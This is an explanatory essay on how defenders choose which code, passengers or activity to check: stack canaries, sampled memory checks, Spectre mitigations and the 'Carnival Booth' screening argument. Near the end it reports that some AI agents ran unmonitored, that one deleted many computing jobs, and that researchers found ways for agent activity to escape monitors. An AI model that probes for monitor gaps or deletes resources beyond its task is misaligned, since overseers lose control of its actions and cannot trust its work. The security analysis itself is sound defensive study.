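When a program calls a function, the processor saves the return address, the location where the program will continue once the function finishes, in an area of memory called the stack. The function keeps its temporary data, called local variables, next to the return address. One of these variables may be a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory, such as 20 bytes for a name (one byte holds one English letter).

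In C and C++, which most operating systems are written in, nothing automatically stops a program from copying 50 bytes into a 20-byte buffer. This error, called a buffer overflow, overwrites the next 30 bytes of memory, which may include the return address. Usually the program just crashes, but if an attacker supplied the data, the altered address can give them control of it.

A stack canary (Microsoft calls it a cookie) is a secret, usually random number stored between a function's local variables and its return address. The compiler adds a few instructions at the start of the function to put the number there, and a few at the end to compare it with a reference copy. An overflow that runs from the buffer to the return address overwrites the canary on the way. If the two numbers differ, the program shuts down before it can use the return address.

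Shutting down the program is a crude response, but Microsoft's Michael Howard, in *Protecting Your Code with Visual C++ Defenses*, considered it far better than running an attacker's code. Canaries also avoid the false alarms that limit many other checks. In *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*, Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of small faulty programs and their corrected versions, and no canary raised an alarm on a corrected one. The reason to leave functions unprotected is therefore almost entirely overhead.

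Even a protected function is not completely safe, because the program checks the canary only when the function returns and cannot detect an overflow that doesn't overwrite the canary.

### Three rules for choosing functions

The open-source compiler GCC at first protected only functions with a local array, or row, of at least eight characters. Such arrays usually hold text, and programs had traditionally suffered overflows when handling text, so the rule covered the places where overflows were most likely. The Linux developer Kees Cook reports in *-fstack-protector-strong* (2014) that several Linux distributions lowered the limit to four characters because a limit of eight missed functions that needed protection.

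GCC could also protect every function, including those with nothing to overflow. Google's Chrome OS team used this setting for a long time. Han Shen, a team member, wrote on GCC's mailing list in 2013 that it caused a big slowdown on Atom and Arm processors, which are common in small, low-power devices. But the team considered the original rule too weak.

Shen therefore wrote a rule in between, called "strong", which became part of GCC in 2014. It gives a function a canary if at least one of these conditions holds:

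- The function has a local array of any type or length, including one inside a larger structure.
- The function takes the memory address of a local variable, and stores it or passes it to another function.
- The function ties a local variable to a particular processor register, which few programs do.

The second condition matters because code that has a variable's address can write past the variable's end. A function that only adds two numbers never passes a variable's address to other code, so it stays exempt. Shen (2012) proposed the rule and described it as a big gain in performance over protecting everything, for a small loss of security.

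Cook counted how many functions each rule would cover in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Rule | Functions with a canary | Share of functions | Size of the code (bytes) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No canaries | 0 | 0% | 11,430,641 | – |
| Original rule | 1,015 | 2.81% | 11,468,490 | 0.33% |
| Strong rule | 7,401 | 20.5% | 11,692,790 | 2.24% |
| Every function | 36,110 | 100% | not measured | not measured |

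Cook reports a 2.24% increase, but dividing the added bytes by the size of the unprotected kernel gives 2.29%. Under the strong rule, each canary adds about 35 bytes. If the remaining functions needed the same amount, protecting all 36,110 would make the code roughly 11% larger.

The strong rule covers seven times as many functions as the original one, but Cook saw no measurable change in speed. In notes on the kernel change, archived by Openwall (2013), Cook justifies the wider rule by noting that attackers had also exploited overflows in functions that don't handle text.

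### The animated-cursor flaw

Windows loads animated mouse pointers from small files. According to *Update on Microsoft Security Advisory 935423* (Budd, 2007), Microsoft learned of a flaw in the code that reads these files on December 20, 2006, through a private report from the security company Determina. Attackers were using the flaw by the following March. According to *An inside look into building and releasing MS07-017* (Reavey, 2007), the fix took three months to develop, and Microsoft released it within five days of hearing about the attacks.

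The flaw was a stack buffer overflow in a function that had no canary, even though Microsoft had compiled the code with canaries switched on. *GS cookie protection* (2009), by Microsoft's security response team (MSRC), explains that the compiler mainly looked for buffers that could hold text. The vulnerable function had set aside space for the file's header, a structure of nine numbers such as the picture's width and height. Each number took up more memory than a text character, so the compiler did not add a canary.

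MSRC expects that a canary would have detected the overflow and stopped the program when the function returned. It adds that an attack might still have been possible, but harder to develop and often far less reliable.

Another of Microsoft's defences had missed the same function. While developing Windows Vista, the company banned several functions that copy text and replaced more than 140,000 uses of them. The cursor code used a general-purpose copying function that was not on the list. In both defences, Microsoft assumed that overflows come from handling text, so neither caught an overflow of plain numbers.

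Such mistakes would also have been hard to find by searching the source code. In his review of the incident, quoted in Redmond magazine's *News Analysis* (2007), Howard explains that tools cannot reliably pick out dangerous uses of the copying function without raising many false alarms. He also acknowledged that Microsoft had seen overflows in functions without a canary before. One was a 2006 flaw in the Office program Publisher, which again involved a structure of plain numbers. Microsoft therefore had evidence against its selection rule before attackers used the cursor flaw, though perhaps too little to justify changing the compiler for every program.

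### How Microsoft widened its rule

Changing the compiler for everyone would take years, so Microsoft first relied on an optional, stricter rule that programmers could turn on for individual source files. The rule protects any function that takes the address of a local variable. In an example in Microsoft's *Hardening Stack-based Buffer Overrun Detection in VC++ 2005 SP1*, it raised the number of protected functions from 39 to 56 out of 761 (5.1% to 7.4%). A reply below the article confirms that the rule would have protected the cursor function.

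Partly because of the cursor flaw, Microsoft applied the stricter rule to several Windows components that read files, starting with the first service pack for Vista. This put the extra canaries where hostile data was most likely to arrive, but someone had to identify the risky files. The cursor code was already in Windows 2000, before Microsoft adopted its current security process, and old code that has worked for years is easy to overlook.

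For Visual Studio 2010, Microsoft planned a wider rule for all programs. MSRC's *Enhanced GS in Visual Studio 2010* (2009) lists arrays of almost any type and structures of plain data, like the cursor header, as the two main additions. The rule leaves out arrays of pointers (numbers that give locations in memory) and structures that contain pointers. MSRC judged that protecting all structures would probably add too much overhead, and reasoned that programs read documents and media from untrusted files all the time but seldom read memory addresses from them.

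The new rule was still a guess about which functions were at risk, but a better-informed one, because Microsoft had based it on past security flaws and performance measurements. A structure holding three numbers and a pointer can overflow as easily as one holding four numbers, but the compiler would exempt the first only because it was less likely to receive an attacker's data.

Microsoft offset the overhead of some of the new canaries by removing old ones that did nothing. If a function copies data into a buffer only once, and the code limits the copy to the buffer's size, the compiler can prove that the buffer will not overflow and leave out the canary. Leaving it out loses no protection as long as the proof is correct. The stricter optional rule had no such exemption and added canaries even for single numbers whose address the function used safely.

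### The same gap in FreeBSD in 2026

Other projects kept the original rule for much longer. FreeBSD is an open-source operating system that companies often use on servers. Its *Add a build knob for _FORTIFY_SOURCE* documents that in 2024 the project built its ordinary programs with the strong rule but still built the kernel, where a successful attack does the most damage, with the original one.

In March 2026, FreeBSD fixed a kernel overflow that could have let someone without an account run code on another machine. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported it, according to Mark Johnston's *rpcsec_gss* fix (2026). On May 20, FreeBSD (2026) announced a fix for another kernel overflow. A developer pointed out on FreeBSD's mailing list that the buffer was an array of numbers identifying groups of users. The original rule did not cover such arrays because they don't count as text, just as Microsoft's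 rule had not covered the cursor header.

Two days later, Johnston changed one line to switch the kernel to the strong rule, which GCC had offered for twelve years. The *kernel* change (Johnston, 2026) raised the number of protected functions from about 1,500 to about 9,000. According to the accompanying note, the strong rule would have made both flaws harder to exploit.

The overhead was small here as well. In measurements from FreeBSD's review of the change, the original rule made the kernel's code 0.47% larger than it was without canaries, and the strong rule made it 2.10% larger. No version was consistently fastest in the speed tests. Johnston suspected that the small differences came from how the added instructions shifted the rest of the code in memory, and cautioned that the tests were not ideal for this purpose.

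On the same day, Johnston's *vmm/arm64* change (2026) removed canaries from one file, which contains code that helps switch between virtual machines on Arm processors. That code runs in a mode where the software behind the canary check is unavailable, so the exemption would be needed however much computing power was available.

### What protecting every function costs

Depuydt and colleagues measured the performance overhead on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of demanding programs. The "rate" tests measured how much work the machine could complete when running four copies of each program at once, and the "speed" tests measured how quickly it finished a single job using several threads. They also tested a shadow stack, a processor feature that keeps a protected second copy of every return address and compares the two when a function returns.

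| Protection | Slowdown in rate tests | Slowdown in speed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries under the strong rule | 0.09% | 0.42% |
| Canaries in every function | 2.18% | 3.21% |
| Shadow stack | 0.99% | 0.40% |

Protecting every function reduced performance about 24 times as much as the strong rule did in the rate tests, and about eight times as much in the speed tests. In Cook's kernel, it would have added only about five times as many canaries as the strong rule. The programs differ, so the comparison is loose, but a canary's overhead does depend on how often its function runs. Some very short functions run millions of times a second, and a few added instructions are a large share of their work. Protecting these functions adds the most overhead, but they often have no arrays and so are the least likely to overflow.

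A slowdown of 2–3% would be acceptable for many programs, but it would still be a noticeable expense across a large group of servers. These figures are averages from one recent Intel processor, and the slowdown from full coverage may be different on the small chips that led Google to abandon it.

Depuydt and colleagues also tested how many overflows each rule caught, using the Juliet test suite, a public collection of small programs with deliberate mistakes. Protecting every function caught hardly any more overflows than the strong rule did. This is limited support for the strong rule, because the tests consist largely of overflowing arrays and the rule covers every function that has a local array. The suite contains few flaws outside the rule's coverage, so the results cannot show how much protection those flaws would need. The researchers also caution that the suite was not designed to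 test attacks.

The choice of compiler mattered more than the step from strong to full coverage. Clang, another open-source compiler, caught substantially more overflows than GCC with the same kind of canary. The two compilers arrange variables differently in memory. If a second array lies between the overflowing one and the canary, the excess data may damage the second array and stop before it reaches the canary, so the overflow goes undetected even though the function counts as covered.

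### Judging the bet

The original rule reduced overhead by protecting only the functions where programmers seemed most likely to make mistakes. In Cook's kernel, it covered 2.8% of functions, so it would have covered only 2.8% of overflows if they had been spread evenly. But if half of all overflows occurred in the text-handling functions it selected, each of those functions would be about 35 times as likely to contain an overflow as an exempt one, and a canary there would be correspondingly more useful. When canaries were new and processors were slower, it made sense to put them in those functions first.

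Known attacks are a biased measure of how well selective protection worked, because an overflow in an exempt function can become a famous security incident, while one that a canary turns into a crash attracts little attention. MSRC mentions one likely success. By 2009, it knew of no working attack on a serious Windows flaw from 2006 on the versions of Windows that had the protection.

The rule also gave attackers a reason to look for overflows outside text buffers. Even if the original guess about where mistakes occur was right, a growing share of successful attacks would exploit functions the rule left unprotected.

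The strong rule relies much less on guesses about where programmers will make mistakes. A function with no local arrays that never gives out the address of a local variable has very little that could overflow. Most of the 79.5% of kernel functions that the rule leaves unprotected are therefore exempt because they offer few opportunities for a mistake. The original rule, by contrast, left out thousands of functions that had arrays or gave out addresses, on the theory that mistakes there would be rare.

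The original rule was a reasonable first choice, but keeping it permanently is hard to defend, because from 2014 a project using GCC could close most of the gap with about 2% more code and little or no loss of speed. FreeBSD's kernel developers did so only after two serious flaws.

A rule designed for one programming language can also work badly for another. Compilers for C and for Rust, a newer language, can share underlying software called LLVM. LLVM applies the selection rules to an intermediate version of the program, in which variable types no longer have a reliable meaning. In a test file, Rust's developers describe the resulting choices as incoherent. For example, the basic rule adds a canary to a function that passes on a large structure without any arrays, but not to one with two small arrays of bytes. The harm is limited in Rust because its own checks stop most overflows first.

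### Current guidance and the shadow stack

The strong rule is now the usual recommendation. The *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, recommends it for nearly all applications because it balances coverage and speed well. The guide suggests protecting every function mainly when a project's compiler is too old to offer the strong rule. Red Hat's *Options for hardening code with the GCC* includes the strong rule in its recommended minimum for programs on the company's version of Linux.

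OpenSSF also warns about functions compiled with no stack-protection rule in effect. GCC's developers leave some protections off by default and rely on Linux distributions or programmers to turn them on. A program can also include a precompiled library that lacks canaries, and rebuilding the program does not add them.

On small devices, this matters more than the choice between rules. A 2022 study from the NDSS security conference, cited in a FOSDEM talk about the guide, found canaries in 85.3% of desktop program files but only 29.7% of those from embedded systems, such as the computers inside routers and appliances. These devices often have slow processors, so their makers have more reason to leave out checks, though the percentages do not show whether that is why fewer of their files have canaries.

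A shadow stack does not need a rule for choosing which functions to protect, because the processor checks the return address of every function. Across all the compiler settings that Depuydt and colleagues tried, it caught the overflow in 1,217 tests where canaries missed it, and canaries caught it in 163 tests where the shadow stack missed it. But with the compiler's optimisations turned off, the best canary settings caught more overflows than the shadow stack. A shadow stack misses an overflow that damages other data but stops before the return address.

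The researchers reduced this weakness by making Clang place arrays next to the return address, as it does when it adds canaries. With this arrangement in every function, the shadow stack caught substantially more overflows than canaries did. It slowed the programs by 0.80% in the rate tests, about a third of the slowdown from full canary coverage, and by 0.25% in the speed tests, less than a tenth of the slowdown from full coverage.

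Many computers cannot yet use the shadow stack. On Linux, it needs a fairly recent Intel or AMD processor, kernel version 6.6 or later, and a recent system library. OpenSSF recommends building programs with support for it, but it stays off until someone also enables it at run time.

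## Checks removed from busy code and processor defences used only in some cases

A stack canary adds a few instructions to each function call. Stronger tools check nearly every read and write a program makes, so they catch many errors that never reach a return address, but they slow the program far more. AddressSanitizer, a widely used example, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and checks before every access that it falls outside them. It slows programs by 73% on average, so developers mostly use it for testing and leave it out of released versions.

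*High System-Code Security with Low Overhead* (Wagner, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to keep some of this protection in released programs. Its tool, ASAP, measures how much each check slows the program and removes the slowest checks until the total slowdown is within a set limit. ASAP does not consider risk when choosing which checks to remove.

### Keeping the cheap checks

The developer first builds the program with every check in place and runs it on a typical workload, often the program's own test suite. ASAP counts how many times each check runs and multiplies the count by an estimate of the processor time per run. It also measures how much slower the program is with all the checks (o_max), and with the checks removed but the rest of the tool's machinery still running (o_min). If ASAP keeps checks that account for a fraction c of the total checking cost, then

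overhead = o_min + c × (o_max − o_min)

With a budget of 5%, an o_min of 4% and an o_max of 54%, c is 1 ÷ 50, so the remaining checks may use 2% of the original checking time. ASAP keeps the checks that take the least time, adding them in order until they reach that limit.

A few checks in busy loops account for most of the time spent on checking, so a program can keep far more than 2% of its checks while spending only 2% of its time on them. In the compression program bzip2, which has 3,864 checks, the most time-consuming check takes as much time as the 3,414 least time-consuming ones combined. Across the programs that Wagner and colleagues tested, removing 1% of the checks eliminated 47% of the overhead on average. ASAP could typically keep 87% of the checks with a slowdown of less than 5%.

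That average covers only programs in which the checks caused most of the slowdown. In six of the 14 standard test programs run with AddressSanitizer, the tool's other work, such as keeping a record of which memory is forbidden, was enough to slow the program by more than 5%. ASAP can stay within the limit for those programs only by removing the protection entirely. The Python interpreter was still 55% slower after ASAP had removed its most time-consuming checks.

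### Whether busy code is safe code

Removing the checks that take the most running time makes sense if code that runs constantly has few flaws left. Wagner and colleagues argue that such code does have few flaws, because someone would notice a mistake there. In the Python interpreter, the 100 checks that take the most time account for 29% of the time spent on checks, and nearly all of them protect core parts that any Python program uses.

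Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, was in a rarely used feature. OpenSSL's test suite never ran that feature, so ASAP estimated that the check against the flaw would cause no slowdown and kept it. Even after the researchers added tests that used the feature heavily, ASAP kept the check at a setting that reduced a web server's throughput by only 5%.

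They also surveyed memory flaws published in 2014 and located the error in 145 cases. By their criteria, 121 of these (83%) were in rarely run code, and the other 24 might have been in busy code. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because if ASAP keeps 87% of the checks, it would cover about 87% of flaws even if they were spread evenly over the checks. The two percentages come from different programs, and the researchers counted doubtful cases as busy code, so the survey doesn't contradict their argument either.

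A comparison within Python is better evidence. At a setting that removed 8% of all checks, ASAP removed 5% of the checks in code that developers later had to fix. Removing the checks that take the most running time therefore loses somewhat fewer useful ones than removing the same number at random would, but most of ASAP's advantage comes from how unevenly running time is spread across the checks.

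These figures describe where programmers happen to make mistakes. An attacker needs only one unchecked flaw and can choose where to look for it. Suppose each flaw in a program has an independent 17% chance of being in code without checks. If the program has four flaws, the chance that at least one is unchecked is slightly better than even. With ten flaws, it is about 84%. ASAP also removes the same checks from every copy of a build, so an attacker who can study one copy learns where checks are missing in all of them.

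An attacker cannot move a flaw into busy code the way someone can reword a message to get past a classifier, which limits the damage from removing checks there. But busy code has mostly handled ordinary input, and a loop that has processed billions of normal files may never have processed one designed to break it. Wagner and colleagues recommend measuring how much time the checks take with a workload that also tests the busy parts thoroughly, so that there is at least some reason to trust the code that loses its checks.

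They also suggest a random version, in which checks that take longer to run are more likely to be removed. Copies of the program would then differ, so an attacker could not be sure that a particular victim's copy lacked the check. A failed attack could reveal a flaw that only the attacker had known about. The researchers leave this version for future work.

### Random memory checks across millions of machines

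Google, Apple, Meta and Mozilla have put a different kind of random check into widely used software. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of tools that guard a tiny random share of the memory blocks a program requests while it runs. The tools detect when a program runs past the end of a block or uses a block after giving it back, which are both common mistakes.

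The method dates from 1987, when a tool called Electric Fence gave every block its own region of memory with inaccessible regions beside it. The processor raises a fault as soon as the program accesses one of these inaccessible regions. Guarding every block this way can multiply memory use a hundredfold and slow the program by a similar factor. GWP-ASan guards only a few blocks and handles the rest normally, so on average it adds almost no memory use or delay.

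Meta's Facebook and Messenger apps for Android sample at a rate of one in 1,000 by default. Android randomly switches the tool on in one of every 128 process launches, then randomly picks blocks to guard, at most 16 at a time. This uses about 140 kilobytes of extra memory on an average device. The Linux kernel's version selects a block at a fixed interval, a tenth of a second by default, so a flood of requests cannot increase its overhead.

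The tools had found a large number of bugs by 2023, many of which had escaped testing.

| Where the tool ran | What it found |
|---|---|
| Google's servers | More than 2,200 bugs that developers fixed, 2019–2023 |
| Chrome | 271 reported bugs, 176 of them possibly exploitable |
| Android system processes | 1,972 distinct faults in 60 days, a few probably due to faulty hardware |
| Apple's systems | 1,438 fixed bugs since April 2021, some in code unchanged for over 20 years |
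| Test version of Firefox | 9 bugs |
| Google's Linux kernels | More than 60 bugs |

In Chrome, about 80% of the reports were the first filed about the crash they described. Each report records where the program requested the block and, if relevant, gave it back, so developers can often find the mistake without reproducing the crash.

Sampling works for the vendor because it receives reports from all the machines. Suppose the tool catches one in 100,000 occurrences of a bug. If the bug occurs a million times a day across all phones, the vendor receives about ten reports a day, and a single report may be enough to fix it. But if someone uses the same bug once to attack one phone, the chance of detection is one in 100,000. An attacker who uses it once on each of 1,000 phones has about a 1% chance of setting off the tool at least once, by the formula for sampled agent traffic.

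Serebryany and colleagues therefore write that GWP-ASan is not a security mitigation. In Android 14, its default mode for apps would not stop an attack even if it happened to detect the faulty access. It files a report, then turns itself off and lets the access go ahead, because many apps contain such bugs and Google did not want a system update to make them crash.

The owner of a single phone still benefits later, when the vendor fixes a bug that an attacker could have exploited. That benefit is smallest for bugs that are almost never triggered by accident, which are the ones attackers most want. About half of the bugs in Google's data appeared only once, and Serebryany and colleagues suspect that many more occur too rarely for the tool to have caught them.

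GWP-ASan and ASAP have nearly opposite gaps. GWP-ASan samples memory requests at random, so it mostly checks busy code, which makes most of the requests, while ASAP removes checks from busy code and keeps them elsewhere. The Linux kernel's version of GWP-ASan partly corrects for the bias towards busy code. When three quarters of its guarded slots are in use, it skips requests from any place in the code that already has a guarded block. Serebryany and colleagues suggest that other versions should also favour rarer requests, since busy code gets more testing.

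### Spectre barriers where the compiler recognises a pattern

Some flaws are in the processor itself, and software can only work around them. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its cache, a small and fast memory. Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, exploit these traces. The attacker influences the guesses so that the discarded work reads secret data, and then infers the data from the traces.

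A compiler can prevent one form of Spectre by inserting barriers, instructions that make the processor wait until it knows which branch the program will take. Putting a barrier at every branch would slow programs considerably. In *Spectre Mitigations in Microsoft's C/C++ Compiler*, Kocher (2018) added barriers by hand to the main loop of a common cryptographic function, and the function ran 59.4% slower.

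Microsoft's compiler analysed the code and inserted barriers only where it recognised a dangerous pattern. Microsoft reported that it had built all of Windows this way without any worrying slowdown. This surprised Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, who wrote 15 short vulnerable functions to test the compiler. It protected two, both very close to the example in the original Spectre paper, and left the other 13 unprotected without warning the programmer.

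Kocher wrote the 15 functions to see how far he could depart from the published example, so two out of 15 is not an estimate of coverage in real programs. The result does show that small changes in how a programmer writes the same operation could remove the protection. Kocher also inferred that Microsoft's performance figures were good largely because barriers were missing.

Partial coverage is less useful here than it is for canaries. A canary protects its own function even if other functions have none, but a single exploitable pattern anywhere in a program, even in a library unrelated to security, can expose all of the program's memory. Reducing the number of such patterns only makes an attacker's search longer.

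Microsoft replied that its compiler could not cover every case without inserting many unnecessary barriers, which would slow programs significantly. Kocher agreed, but thought that when developers ask for protection, the compiler should insert barriers everywhere except where it can prove that the code is safe. If the compiler's analysis is weak, Kocher's rule makes the program slower, which developers notice and can correct, whereas Microsoft's rule leaves vulnerable code unprotected without anyone noticing.

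Microsoft's *More Spectre Mitigations in MSVC* (2020) introduced two settings that give more complete protection than the original option. One of them adds barriers for every instruction that reads from memory. Microsoft's guidance for developers still describes the original option as covering a limited set of vulnerable patterns.

### The Linux defence that became optional

Linux developers faced a similar choice with another form of Spectre, in which one program corrupts the processor's guesses for a different program. Many processors run two threads (streams of instructions) on each core at once, and both threads share the branch predictor, the memory that holds the guesses. Clearing the predictor when the core switches between programs doesn't help while two programs run side by side. Processor makers therefore added a mode called STIBP, which stops one thread from influencing certain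 guesses made for the other.

In late 2018, Linux developers turned STIBP on for every program and added it to several versions already in use. Users soon complained that their computers had become much slower. In *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (Torvalds, 2018), the creator of Linux objected that some workloads had lost 50% of their speed and that nobody had mentioned the slowdown during the discussion. Torvalds added that people who worried about such attacks had already stopped running two threads per core. Another developer, Jiri Kosina, had measured the effect beforehand but found the results too noisy to support a conclusion. Kosina also recalled a press report of slowdowns between 3% and 20%.

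*Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) describes the compromise that followed. Developers first withdrew the change from most of the versions that had received it. By the start of December they had merged a new rule that left STIBP off by default for most programs, applying it only to those that requested it or ran in a common type of sandbox, which restricts what a program may do. An administrator could still turn it on for all programs.

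Sandboxes often hold code from strangers, such as the scripts on a web page, so they were a plausible place for this rule to apply the defence. The rule also meant that the slowdown fell on the users who wanted the defence. But a program that handles secrets outside a sandbox had to request it, and its developers had to know to do so. A commenter under Corbet's article noted that Linux has very limited means of telling which threads trust each other. If the kernel had this information, it could apply the defence exactly where two programs had reason to distrust each other, without either having to request it.

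### VMScape and the missing flush

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines, called guests, on one physical computer, called the host. The hypervisor, the software that keeps guests apart, often includes an ordinary program on the host, such as QEMU, that handles tasks like access to virtual disks.

Linux protected ordinary programs from each other partly by flushing the branch predictor when a core switched between them. Such a switch usually accompanies a change from one owner's code to another's, but the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that a core can go from running a guest to running QEMU without one. A guest could therefore influence the branch predictions that the processor made for QEMU.

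Researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack across this boundary, in September 2025. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, a malicious guest could read the memory of an unmodified QEMU program on an AMD Zen 4 processor at 32 bytes per second, exposing disk encryption keys. At that speed, an attacker would need about a year to copy a gigabyte, but only one second to copy a 32-byte key after finding it. The underlying weakness affects all AMD Zen generations up to the fifth and several generations of Intel processors.

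Linux has fixed the flaw with another conditional defence. The kernel records whether a core has run a guest that could be malicious. If it has, the kernel flushes the predictor before the core next runs an ordinary program on the host. The kernel skips the flush if the guest resumes before an ordinary program runs.

This condition is much safer than the one for STIBP. It skips the flush only when no program that the guest could have influenced has run on the host, whereas the 2018 rule exempted programs that were still open to attack. The ETH Zurich researchers found that flushing the predictor selectively slows the system very little in common situations. According to Linux Journal's *VMScape*, a more cautious setting flushes it every time a guest hands control to the host, which may slow the system more. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* notes that other defences may protect the host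 on some Intel processors with less overhead than a full flush.

The flush does not help when a guest and the host's program run at the same time on two threads of one core. The kernel documentation recommends STIBP for complete protection in that case, the defence that Linux stopped applying to most programs in 2018. The kernel warns administrators if their systems run two threads per core without STIBP. Some newer Intel processors have equivalent protection built in.

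### Two gaps that seemed harmless separately

In 2018, Torvalds asked for a default with less overhead, modelled on Linux's handling of L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors that can let a guest virtual machine read data left in a core's innermost cache. In *Rain* (2026), Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues found that the usual defences against L1TF were still incomplete seven years later.

A complete software fix would mean switching off a processor feature that virtual machines depend on for speed, which cloud companies consider too expensive. Instead, they flush the cache before a guest runs and avoid running two customers' guests on the same core at once. Linux can flush every time, or only after the core has run kernel code that developers have not audited. Under either setting, the hypervisor may still run on one thread while a guest runs on the other. Preventing this would mean leaving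 the second thread idle whenever the hypervisor runs, which would greatly reduce speed. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit such brief overlaps.

The second gap was in the defence against Spectre. Developers look for and remove code patterns that allow a full attack, but they had left many partial patterns in place because those do no harm alone.

Hertogh and colleagues combined the two gaps. On Google's cloud, they extracted a web server's secret key from another virtual machine in an average of 15 hours. They had Google's permission and attacked only their own virtual machines, on computers no other customer was using. On Amazon's cloud, they obtained only harmless data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' sensitive data out of its own reach. That protection doesn't depend on anyone correctly judging which code is dangerous.

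Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks, so a later review would not have made up for the missing protection. Linux has since removed the partial pattern that the researchers used, and both companies have deployed the change. VUSec, the research group behind the work, says such patterns are still very common, so removing this one closes one route, but others may exist. Google has also added a defence that separates memory more strictly inside the hypervisor.

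## How exempt cases have been found

A check can't flag cases it never runs on, so exempt cases have to be found in other ways. There are public examples of five such ways.

- Someone reads about the gap in a document or in the code. Experts warned, as *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* recounts, that the barcode on a boarding pass revealed whether the passenger would get a full or a limited check.
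- Someone tries many cases and looks at the results. Paul Kocher discovered that Microsoft's compiler was leaving out Spectre barriers by giving it 15 vulnerable functions and examining what it produced.
- Someone knows the system from the inside. A few contractors found a flaw in a platform they worked on that led to Anthropic models with no blocking biology classifiers, and Anthropic heard about it through an outside tip.
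- Something goes wrong. Anthropic learned that some of its agents were running unmonitored when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.
- The defender goes looking. In early 2026, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic found new ways for agent activity to escape the monitors, and Anthropic has since closed some of them.

The METR researcher played the part of an AI model and needed only modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Today's most advanced models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, which a monitor can read, whereas a person can plan in private. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is reassuring only where a monitor reads the reasoning, and in August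 2026 Anthropic checked every reasoning step only in its most common agent scaffolds.

In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Both companies that let outsiders run such a test had weaknesses they hadn't known about, so companies that have never allowed one probably have some as well.

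### The argument of "Carnival Booth"

Finding exempt cases by trial requires no documents or inside access, so it is the hardest method for a defender to block. The best-known analysis of this method concerns airports. In 1999 the US aviation authority introduced CAPS, software that compared passengers with a secret profile of a likely terrorist. Everyone walked through a metal detector, and those who best matched the profile got a more thorough search.

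Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for an MIT course, argued that picking passengers by profile could catch fewer attackers than picking the same number at random. They worked out how CAPS operated from news articles, interviews with airport staff, government reports and software companies' prototypes. They never saw the profile itself, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Because passengers can tell when guards unpack their bags or take them aside, a terrorist group can send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and learn which of them are not selected.

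In their model, an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the basic screening 25% of the time. If s is the attacker's chance of a thorough search, then

chance of catching the attacker = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

With random selection, s is 8% whatever the attackers do. With CAPS, the airport might choose 6% of passengers by profile and another 2% at random. For a group member whom the profile is certain not to select, s is only 2%.

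| How the airport selects passengers | Attacker's chance of a thorough search | Share of attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 8% at random | 8% | 29% |
| 6% by profile, 2% at random; the profile ignores the attacker | 2% | 26% |
| 8% at random, with basic screening that catches 40% | 8% | 43% |

The profile does three percentage points worse than random selection (Chakrabarti and Strauss write four, but the difference between their figures is three). They chose the 75% and 25% arbitrarily. Other values would change the size of the gap, but the profile would still do worse as long as a thorough search catches more than a basic one.

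The three-point loss matters because the airport introduced the profile expecting a large gain. If the profile flagged half of all attackers and none of them had tested it, the same formula would give 51%. The profile only has to flag more than 6% of the attackers who turn up with weapons to beat random selection. Whether it does depends mostly on whether attackers can find out beforehand if it flags them.

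Avoiding extra screening on one flight doesn't show that a passenger will avoid it on the next, because CAPS picked the highest scores on each flight and the other passengers change. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated terrorist groups that required members to fly between one and ten times without being picked before an attack, with 7,000 attacks for each setting. Scores followed a bell curve, with terrorists averaging 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30 under a moderately good profile. Under a very good profile, terrorists averaged 70 and other passengers 20. When a group required four flights without being picked, the profile did worse than random selection, and at six it was useless.

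A better profile made little difference to this result. It flags more members of the group, but the group sends only someone the profile has not flagged. The simulation counts attacks only after the group has found such a person, so it leaves out the effort of finding one. If each recruit had an independent 90% chance of being flagged, a group would have to try ten recruits on average to find one who got through even once.

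Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended spending the money on the screening that everyone goes through. Switching to random selection adds three percentage points to the share of attackers caught when a group has already tested the profile. Raising the basic detection rate from 25% to 40% then adds another 14. Basic screening is also much harder to rehearse against, since anyone testing whether a bag search detects explosives has to bring explosives and risk arrest. If the government insisted on keeping CAPS, they wrote, it should hide the result from passengers, for example by scanning flagged suitcases in more detail out of sight.

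Many AI checks already hide the result. An agent gets no sign that an offline monitor has read its trace, and a user whose message goes through usually can't tell whether a second classifier examined it. A refusal has to be visible, and an attacker can learn from it. Seeing refusals may not make the search easy, though. Anthropic's paid red-teamers could see every refusal and still needed an average of 33 hours for a serious attack on its first cascade.

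### What the airport argument leaves out

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, point out that a trial can also give a discouraging result. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Basic screening would stop the attack 20% of the time, and a thorough search would stop it 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person, and the airport selects nobody at random.

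Without a trial flight, the terrorist's chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, which is enough to go ahead. With a trial flight, the terrorist has a 60% chance of learning of the flag and giving up, and a 40% chance of passing unflagged and then succeeding 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack therefore falls to 32%, because the trial prevents the attacks that would have succeeded despite a thorough search.

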